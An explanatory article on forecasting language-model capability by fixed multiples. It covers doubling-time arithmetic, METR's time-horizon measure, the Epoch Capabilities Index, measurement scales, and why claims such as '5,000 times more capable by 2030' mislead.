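# Projecting language-model capability by fixed multiples, and why such projections are unreliable

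## What a fixed-multiple projection is and how it is calculated

A fixed-multiple projection is a forecast that multiplies today's value by the same factor for each period of equal length. Savings at a constant interest rate grow this way. The number of transistors on a microchip also did for decades, doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Recently, people have applied the same method to artificial intelligence, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Forecasters say that AI becomes "twice as capable every seven months" or "ten times better each year", and they compound that rate to 2028 or 2030.

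*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists trend extrapolation as a forecasting method alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models that start from computing power. A fixed-multiple projection is the simplest form of trend extrapolation. It requires only a starting value and a growth rate, which is a good part of its appeal. The result can be too high or too low, because growth can slow down or speed up after the forecaster has fixed the rate.

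### A projection to 2030

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, offer a clear specimen. Their main subject is economics: they argue that advanced AI will be more dangerous if companies develop it inside an economy that aims at endless growth. To show how fast the technology is moving, they start from a trend that doubles every seven months. They conclude that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. (GPT-4 and GPT-5 are models that the company OpenAI released in March 2023 and August 2025.)

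A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this learning takes. Sarma and colleagues use "compute" alone more loosely, to mean processing power and hardware in general. To measure what a finished model can do, researchers score it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Most benchmark scores are percentages, so they can't keep doubling because they can't exceed 100.

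The time horizon, which has no such ceiling, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled professionals on most of a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then used the models' successes and failures on the same tasks to calculate the task length at which each model's success rate falls to 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

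A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human needs to complete it, in this case two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not mean an AI can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. An AI agent (a model with tools that let it act step by step) is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

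### The formula

Write C0 for today's value, d for the doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double) and t for the time that has passed, with d and t both in months. The projection is then:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d counts the doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, 21 months contain three doublings, so the value ends at eight times its start. Setting t to 12 gives the annual multiple, 2^(12/d):

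| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Annual multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 |

An annual multiple m converts back to a doubling time of d = 12 / log2(m) months, so tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

The seven-month row is METR's original figure, which METR (2026) restated in its January revision of the measure as a doubling around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, infers a doubling about every 3.5 months from the revised estimates for models released in 2024 and 2025. Halving the doubling time squares the annual multiple, so a doubling time of 3.5 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold for seven months.

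Growth percentages can be misread. O'Neill and colleagues describe their seven-month trend both as annual growth of over 200% and as a more than threefold rise. Both are right, because a quantity that grows by 200% has tripled. A reader who takes "200%" to mean doubling will substantially underestimate the growth, even before compounding.

### Why the trend looks like a straight line

On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, a quantity that keeps doubling seems to do nothing for a long while and then shoots up. Researchers usually draw it on a logarithmic axis instead, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications: 1 minute, 10 minutes, 100 minutes and 1,000 minutes sit the same distance apart. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year climbs the same distance every year, and that is a straight line. The algebra agrees. Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides of the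 formula gives:

log2 C(t) = log2 C0 + t/d

This is the equation of a line with slope 1/d. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and an upward bend means the doubling time has shrunk.

METR's chart of time horizons became famous largely because its line was so straight. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told The New York Times that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". The article, which also ran in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reports that the line had since steepened to a doubling every three to four months.

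The logarithm also makes it easy to fit an exponential curve to a set of measurements. A forecaster can take the logarithms of the measurements and fit a straight line to them in any spreadsheet.

### Where the 5,000 comes from

O'Neill and colleagues used this method on METR's 80% time horizons for the ten models with "gpt" in their names, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They divided every value by GPT-4's, so that GPT-4's became 1, took logarithms and fitted a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the slope of the line, which gave approximately seven months. They then extended the line to the end of 2030.

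Their smaller claims follow from the formula. One year of seven-month doublings gives a factor of 3.3, which they describe as "over three times". Two years give 10.8, which they round to an order of magnitude. Six years contain 10.3 doublings and give about 1,250, which matches their claim that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable by then.

The published factor of 5,000 is harder to reproduce. At one doubling every seven months, the 81.5 months from GPT-4's release in mid-March 2023 to the start of 2030 contain 11.6 doublings, a factor of about 3,200. The 93.5 months to the end of 2030 contain 13.4 doublings, a factor of about 10,500. The fitted line runs to the end of 2030, so the most likely reason the published factor is below 10,500 is that the line passes below GPT-4's own score (a line through ten points need not touch any of them) or rises a little more slowly than the rounded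 seven months suggests. A doubling time of 7.6 months would be enough to give 5,000.

The figure of 200 for GPT-5 seems to follow from the 5,000 for GPT-4, without a second projection. METR's data at the time put GPT-4's 80% horizon at about one minute and GPT-5's at 27 minutes, a ratio of roughly 25, and 5,000 divided by 25 is 200. Compounding seven-month doublings from GPT-5's own score to the end of 2030 would give about 600.

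If GPT-4's horizon was about one minute, then 5,000 times that is about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The forecast is therefore that by 2030 an AI will complete, four times out of five, the kind of test task that takes a skilled person about two weeks. This can be checked in 2030. "Roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4" is the same prediction with the unit of time left out. Whether capability can be multiplied at all is a separate question. O'Neill and colleagues add that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

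In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI made a projection that stays in hours of human labour. It starts from GPT-5's horizon, rounded to three hours, and doubles it every six or seven months. On that assumption, models reach week-long tasks (40 hours) in 2027 and month-long tasks (160 hours) in 2028. The formula gives the same dates, since 40 hours is 3.7 doublings from three hours, or roughly two years, and 160 hours is two more doublings.

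### What people multiply

The formula works for any positive quantity, and people apply it to very different measures of AI's growth. Some measure hardware, such as how many chips exist or how much calculation a chip does per unit of energy. Others measure efficiency, such as how small a model can be and still reach a given score. People also apply the formula to prices, task lengths and, most loosely, "capability" or "intelligence". Capability here means how well a model can do tasks, as distinct from any one score used to measure it.

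O'Neill and colleagues collected doubling times for a number of these quantities. The annual multiples below follow from the formula.

| Quantity | Doubling time in months | Annual multiple | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model to score over 60% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions (size halves) | 3.3 | 12 (shrinkage) | 2022–2024 |
| Training compute of leading models | 5.3 | 4.8 | 2010–2024 |
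| Task length at 80% success | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2019–2025 |
| Installed computing power of Nvidia chips | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2019–2024 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI hardware | 22.7 | 1.4 | 2016–2024 |
| Private investment in AI worldwide | 27.1 | 1.4 | 2013–2024 |

A writer can pick a large or a small figure from this table and report it as the growth rate of "AI".

Price can change a lot while test scores change only a little. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for a model it launched on 17 November. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost, although OpenAI had cut the price per token (a unit of text) by only 20%. OpenAI also put the new model 5.5 points ahead of a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about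 5% of the rival's estimated cost per task. Somebody could turn that last figure into "20 times better", but the multiple would measure the difference in cost, not capability.

Different quantities sometimes grow by the same multiple, so a reader can't tell from the multiple alone which one a speaker means. *METR Time Horizons* notes that three things were all growing about tenfold a year: time horizons, the revenue of AI companies, and effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. The author finds this "a bit suspicious" but leans towards coincidence.

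### From longer tasks to "twice as good"

The most common mistake is to treat a doubling of task length as a doubling of capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report that the radio station carried on 25 February, says that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling. The report later explains correctly that the chart measures the length of a task that an AI can complete half the time, but "twice as good" comes first, and people are likely to repeat it.

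Academics also describe the growing quantity in increasingly general terms without changing the arithmetic. O'Neill and colleagues' data are task lengths at 80% success. In their main text, they call these the "task difficulty" that models can complete, then "AI capabilities", and then describe AI systems as "over three times more capable each year".

The newsletter Understanding AI is more careful with a similar comparison. GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of around three hours, a ratio of 5,400, so the newsletter calls the later tasks 5,400 times "harder", with the word in quotation marks. Thompson, a journalist who reviewed common misunderstandings of METR's chart, quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, on the "bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph".

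### Five choices inside every projection

A headline such as "5,000 times by 2030" gives only the result of a calculation. To get there, a forecaster has to settle five things, whether or not anyone writes them down:

1. The unit is the quantity that the forecaster multiplies, such as minutes of human work, dollars, arithmetic operations or points on a test.
2. The rate is the doubling time, which the forecaster estimates from a particular set of models over a particular run of years.
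3. The curve is the assumption about how that rate behaves later: a fixed multiple keeps it constant, while other curves let it speed up, slow down or run into a ceiling.
4. The time span is how far ahead the forecaster extends the curve, and from which starting date and value.
5. The relevance to real work is whatever the forecaster takes a higher number on the test to mean for the jobs that people actually do.

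## When "ten times as capable" means something

The unit comes first among those choices because it determines whether a multiple has any meaning. Temperature is the usual example. If yesterday was 10 °C and today is 20 °C, today is ten degrees warmer but not twice as hot. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. In kelvins, which count up from absolute zero, they are 283 and 293, a ratio of 1.04. The ratios differ because each scale has its zero in a different place.

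### Order, difference and ratio

An ordinal scale records only order. The steps "cold, lukewarm, hot" could be numbered 1, 2, 3 or 1, 50, 51, because both numberings keep the same order. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. The step from 20 to 30 °C is half the step from 100 to 120 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). A ratio scale also has a true zero, which means none of the quantity. Kelvin temperatures, lengths, hours and dollars all have one, so "twice as much" stays true in any unit. A ten-metre rope is still twice as long as a five-metre rope when both are measured in feet.

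A fixed-multiple projection needs a ratio scale. Suppose a score doubles each year, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. On an interval scale the zero is a convention, so anyone may add 100 to every value. The same results then become 110, 120, 140 and 180, and yearly growth is 9%, 17% and 29% instead of 100%. The differences are still 10, 20 and 40, so the score is still rising faster each year. An ordinal scale doesn't support even that claim, because 1, 2, 3 and 4 would describe the results just as well.

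In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis examines whether common measures of AI support claims like "ten times as capable". He separates two links, one from the number to whatever the test measures and one from there to what people care about. A ranking can hold even if both links are loose, so whoever does better on a maths test is probably better at maths. A multiple needs both to be very tight. They occasionally are, as in sprinting, where speed is what matters and someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, by contrast, Zinedine Zidane was far better than an ordinary professional, but he didn't run ten times faster or kick ten times harder, and footballing ability has no unit in which to state the gap.

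### Percentage scores

Benchmark scores are a ratio scale for correct answers, but not for capability. A model that scores 40% has twice as many correct answers as one that scores 20%. That doesn't make it twice as capable, just as a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. One reason is that a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability, since a pupil who fails every question on a hard test may still know some maths. And on a multiple-choice test with four options, a pupil who knows nothing would score 25% on average by guessing.

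Exponential projections also fail for percentage scores because these can't exceed 100%. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published charts with exponential curves drawn through percentage scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply in another newsletter, extended one of the curves. It showed scores on GDPval, a benchmark that compares models' professional work with that of human experts. The curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April and reach an impossible 110% by summer. The reply also treats levelling scores as evidence that AI itself is slowing, but scores have to level off near 100% however fast the models improve.

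Between floor and ceiling, the size of a gain depends on which questions the designers included. Lizka Vaintrob makes this point in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, using FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect a broad advance in mathematical skill or one new technique that solves 60 similar problems. Sometimes it is even unclear which of two models is more capable. Vaintrob describes one model that solves about 40% of the easier problems and 20% of the hardest, and another that solves about 60% and 5%.

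### Elo ratings and winning odds

Games do offer a real multiple. In the Bradley-Terry model each player has a strength, and the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a strength of zero means losing always. That is a ratio scale. The Elo rating, familiar from chess, is the logarithm of this strength, stretched so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. With S for a rating, and leaving draws aside:

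P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

In Elo ratings, a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning at any level of play, and doubling the odds takes about 120 points. Elo is therefore an interval scale, so a rating twice as high doesn't mean twice the strength. A player rated 2,800 is favored over one rated 1,400 by odds of more than 3,000 to 1.

Treating each question as an opponent turns a benchmark into such a contest. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1:1 and a model that scores 33% has odds of 1:2, so the better one is twice as strong. The two pupils have odds of 3:2 and 2:3, so the better one is 2.25 times as strong. The earlier multiple of 1.5 is also correct, but it compares the number of right answers rather than the odds of answering correctly.

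Odds also depend on how much a contest leaves to luck. Lewis imagines Alice competing for the same jobs as Bob, who is slightly less productive; she is 10% more productive than he is. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can only detect a 50% difference will choose almost at random. Alice's odds can therefore be nearly even or overwhelming with no change in either person's productivity. Similarly, a model that wins 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

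### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses much the same mathematics to put many benchmarks on one scale. Models saturate a benchmark, meaning they solve nearly all of it, within a few years or even months, so old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which overlapped enough to link the tests together. The research group Epoch AI now maintains the index. The equation at its centre is:

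score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Each benchmark's slope, α (alpha), sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes D. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together.

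Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 on the ECI scale): WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in a model therefore looks much smaller on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, which is a good reason to convert both scores to a common scale.

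That scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves C − D unchanged, so the equation predicts the same scores. The scale has no natural unit either, because dividing every C and D by ten and multiplying every α by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and GPT-5 came out at 2.65. Epoch AI later set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5's score was 35% or 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the original paper, depending on the version of Claude, and is 15% above it on the current index. None of these percentages measures anything about the models, and a 10% rise in the ECI is as meaningless as a 10% rise in Celsius temperature.

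Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves but that the differences between them are meaningful. It treats ECI as a linear, interval scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis thinks the intervals are a convention too, because they come from the choice of the logistic curve. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as one from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. With a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead, the last gain is less than a third of the first. Ho and colleagues found that such a line fitted the scores about equally well, so the data don't show which curve is right. Lewis grants that the choice has little effect on the overall picture, partly because models are spread fairly evenly along the scale. A model's ECI has a correlation of about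 0.97 with its rank.

How impressive a new model seems is an unreliable measure of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggested that this was because the models released in between had made GPT-5 less surprising, or because the oldest models had too few scores. Either could be true, and it is hard to say what observation would show which step was larger.

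A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four. By its estimates, models have passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead in fluid intelligence (roughly, solving unfamiliar problems).

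### Loss

Loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, is zero when prediction is perfect, so it is meaningful to say that one model has half the loss of another. But researchers also report the same results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time in November 2026 and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Cutting the loss from 2 to 1 divides the perplexity by 2.7, while cutting it from 1 to 0.5 divides it by only 1.6, so a constant rate of improvement in loss is not constant in perplexity.

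Neither measures how much more a model can do. Lewis compares loss to reaction time, which correlates weakly with intelligence in humans, so reacting twice as fast doesn't make a person twice as clever.

### One set of results, two curves

The time horizon seems to solve the problem because minutes have a true zero, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. METR wanted such a scale from the start. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in an interview for the podcast AXRP that the aim was to have a "Y-axis" (Filan, 2026, *47*). Each ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so researchers had been relying on rough judgment to compare the easy tests of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025.

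The minutes come out of an equation much like Epoch's, however. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes it as:

success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope, which METR fits to each model. Log t corresponds to difficulty in the ECI equation, and log h to capability. METR timed people to find out how hard most of its tasks were, while Epoch AI has to infer difficulty from the models' scores. But if METR reported capability the way Epoch AI does, it would publish log h, and its exponential trend would be a straight line on a linear axis.

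Lewis's main argument starts here. He plotted the models' raw scores on METR's tasks, the plain share they completed, against release date. The result looks very much like METR's own chart with its logarithmic axis, a nearly straight line until about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards. The logarithm of the time horizon is close to linear in the raw score, and each extra six percentage points goes with about one doubling. For an imaginary model that starts at 40% and one hour, that gives:

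| Raw score | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1 hour |
| 46% | 2 hours |
| 52% | 4 hours |
| 58% | 8 hours |
| 64% | 16 hours |

If a new model came out every six months and moved one row down, the same test results would show steady progress in the left column and exponential progress in the right. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides evidence that the columns are closely linked. Horizons estimated from overall success rates alone were usually within 25% of those from the full task-by-task method.

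The ECI fits the pattern too. Ho and colleagues found that time horizon is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), with C on their original scale. This formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Equal steps in C therefore multiply the horizon by equal factors, and Epoch AI estimates that a doubling corresponded to about five points when the index launched. The gently rising ECI chart and the steep time-horizon chart are thus consistent with the same pace of AI progress.

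Lewis suggests that people are the reason hours grow exponentially when scores don't. The time someone needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and their ability. Lewis would need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do far faster. If this is right, a model that improves by equal steps will have exponentially growing time horizons, because METR measures them in human time.

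Psychologists use models of this form for the time people take to answer test questions, and METR's data have the wide spread that such models imply. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code, and METR averages human times with a geometric mean so that a few very slow people don't dominate. A "two-hour task" might therefore have been a one-hour or a four-hour task with a different group of testers. But differences between people on a given task don't establish that time grows exponentially with difficulty, and a rule that holds for test questions may not hold for a week of programming. The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven, though the link between raw score and time horizon doesn't depend on it.

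Lewis then supposes that time horizon is the same thing as capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one version update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers up to and including Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

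The figure of 719 minutes is uncertain. METR found that it falls to 431 when publicly available tasks are excluded, which would make the step roughly half as large as all earlier progress. Lewis also concedes that the step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress if you use 80% success instead of 50%. But the argument works for any steady doubling. If a quantity doubles every six months, the latest six months add as much as all the time before them, and the latest seven months add more.

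The argument is a reason not to call the growth in task length a doubling of capability, but it is no reason to doubt the growth itself. The last doubling of a savings account adds more dollars than all the earlier years, and nobody minds, because dollars are what the saver wanted. The same conclusion sounds absurd for capability only because people use that word for something that didn't seem to double between Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

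### How new benchmarks can bend the scale

Designers mostly write tests that today's models fail and next year's might pass, so new tests keep extending the top of the scale, where the newest models are. Joining new tests to old ones requires an assumption, which for the ECI is that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, shifted and stretched to fit. If newer tests separate models more sharply than that curve allows, steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration when the new tests take over. If they separate models less sharply than it allows, a real acceleration could look like steady progress.

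Lewis found some signs of the former in Epoch AI's data. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They appeared around the same time as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the ECI also began to rise faster around then.

METR's tasks have a similar join, where very short tasks give way to longer ones at a score of about 25%. Long tasks should separate models more sharply. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%, they are one percentage point apart on a single step, but on a task that requires 100 correct steps, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. If both scales bend in the same place, the 2024 acceleration in time horizons doesn't independently confirm the one in the ECI.

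Lewis calls this case far from conclusive, which seems fair. Even if new benchmarks have steeper slopes, the equation may handle them correctly and progress may really have sped up.

### In defence of the time horizon

Several readers replied that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, just as Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths do. Lewis doesn't dispute that one can be converted into the other, but he wants to know which, if either, rises in proportion to what people care about.

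Vaintrob, who is wary of most benchmark scales, is less wary of time horizons because they estimate a real-world quantity. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the measure's developers, makes a narrower defence. It treats any single model's figure as imprecise but defends the long-run rate of growth, because the horizons range over several orders of magnitude. An error that makes every task look twice as long as it is would double every horizon without changing the doubling time. This is a strong defence of the trend in task length, but it doesn't show what else doubles along with it.

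Economic value might link task length to capability, although hours of task length don't add up like hours of paid work. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. Lewis takes this idea seriously and calls economic measures the least bad ones available. But METR counts 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them side by side. A model with a ten-hour horizon may also manage work that no number of one-hour models could finish together, and then "ten times as useful" would be too low. In its paper on limitations, METR also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation.

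One reader objected to the temperature example. Kelvin is a ratio scale, but removing the last degree above absolute zero is far harder than cooling from 285 to 284 kelvins. A true zero therefore doesn't make every step equally important for every purpose. Physicists can still use the scale because they have a theory of what temperature is. Lewis complains that nobody has such a theory for capability.

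### Which claims survive

Calling one model "more capable" than another is usually safe when the gap is large, because models that are better on one benchmark tend to be better on others. If the gap is small, the ranking can depend on how capability is defined. When METR announced Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, it was the longest METR had published, but the model's horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR also tried altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve fitted to them was steeper.

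A multiple is meaningful when it applies to a quantity with a true zero. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, a claim that can be right or wrong. It should specify a success rate and a kind of task. Horizons for operating a computer by sight, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. "A tenth of the computing power for the same score" is equally meaningful. But a forecast can use a meaningful unit and still be unreliable. Revenue in dollars has a true zero, yet a reader of Lewis's post pointed out that by extrapolation Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

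O'Neill and colleagues' factor of 5,000 is a meaningful multiple when it refers to task length, where it equals about 12.3 doublings. At Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling, they are forecasting a rise of about 61 points on the ECI, three times the increase from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

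## How doubling times are measured

How fast task length doubles is hard to establish because it has to be inferred from the slope of a line through a dozen or so points, each of which is also an estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) describes METR's method and applies it to 170 tasks and 13 models released since 2019.

### From human times to a time horizon

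The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

Contractors attempted most of the tasks longer than a minute. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and for beating other testers' times. Its own staff timed the shorter tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Failed attempts don't count, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful timed attempt.

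Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Partial progress on a hard task therefore usually earns no credit.

Suppose an imaginary model attempts five tasks eight times each, with the results in the middle column:

| Task length | Passes out of 8 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
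|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 6 | 83% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 17% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 4% |

METR's S-curve has two adjustable numbers for each model, the horizon h and the slope β. A computer tries different values until the curve makes the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. Here the best fit is an h of 60 minutes and a β of about 1.15 (with natural logarithms), so the 50% time horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

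80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

That gives 18 minutes. With the real tasks, METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, so that one kind of task doesn't dominate the result.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

Suppose the imaginary 60-minute model came out in January 2025, and the same procedure gave 15 minutes for a model from January 2024 and 40 minutes for one from July 2024. The base-2 logarithms of 15, 40 and 60 are 3.9, 5.3 and 5.9. The least-squares line through them rises by 2 in twelve months, which is two doublings, so the doubling time is six months. The July model raises the line slightly but doesn't affect its slope, because it is halfway between the other two in time.

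Kwa and colleagues applied this method to real models and got a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months. To find the margin of error, they randomly redrew the task families, with repeats, then did the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. They repeated this 10,000 times, recalculating the doubling time each time. In 95% of these trials it was between 171 and 249 days, or growth of 2.8 to 4.4 times a year. Both the estimate and the range assume a straight line on the logarithmic chart, although other curves are possible.

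### What new tasks did to the trend

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also switched to different software for running the models, then retested 14 models.

Measured time horizons changed for the same models. The time horizon fell by 35% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and by 57% for the November 2023 version, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. It rose by 55% for GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and only a small share to the software.

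Lower early points and higher late ones make a steeper line. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5 took just under 29 months. On the old estimates this period contained 4.7 doublings, one every six months. On the new ones it contained 5.9, one every five months. METR's own fits, which use more models, show the same effect:

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
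| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns, but both figures rely on the same early data points because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023. In the last row, the change from 109 to 89 days raises the implied annual growth from 10-fold to 17-fold.

METR considers the new set better and thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR had no strict rule for which tasks to include, and it isn't obvious what rule it should have used. Software tasks that take an hour vary enormously, and some are much easier for an AI than others.

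Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. They found a doubling about every 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and that METR also included some open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

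Headline doubling times do not establish a change of pace if they were measured on different tasks. The fall from seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026 suggests that growth became almost twice as fast, but the January 2026 figure was 89 days, or 2.9 months, which suggests that growth slowed between January and November. The tasks changed in both comparisons. There is better evidence for acceleration within a single column of the table, where the tasks are the same and the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later.

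### Why the strongest models have the widest error bars

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower bound.

The imaginary five-task test shows how this happens. Suppose a stronger model passes every attempt at the three shortest tasks, seven out of eight at the four-hour task and five out of eight at the 16-hour task. The fitted curve reaches 50% at about 22 hours, which is longer than any task in the test. One more pass on the 16-hour task would raise this horizon to 38 hours, and two more would raise it to 116 hours. For the weaker model, one more pass on the one-hour task would have raised the horizon only from 60 minutes to 72.

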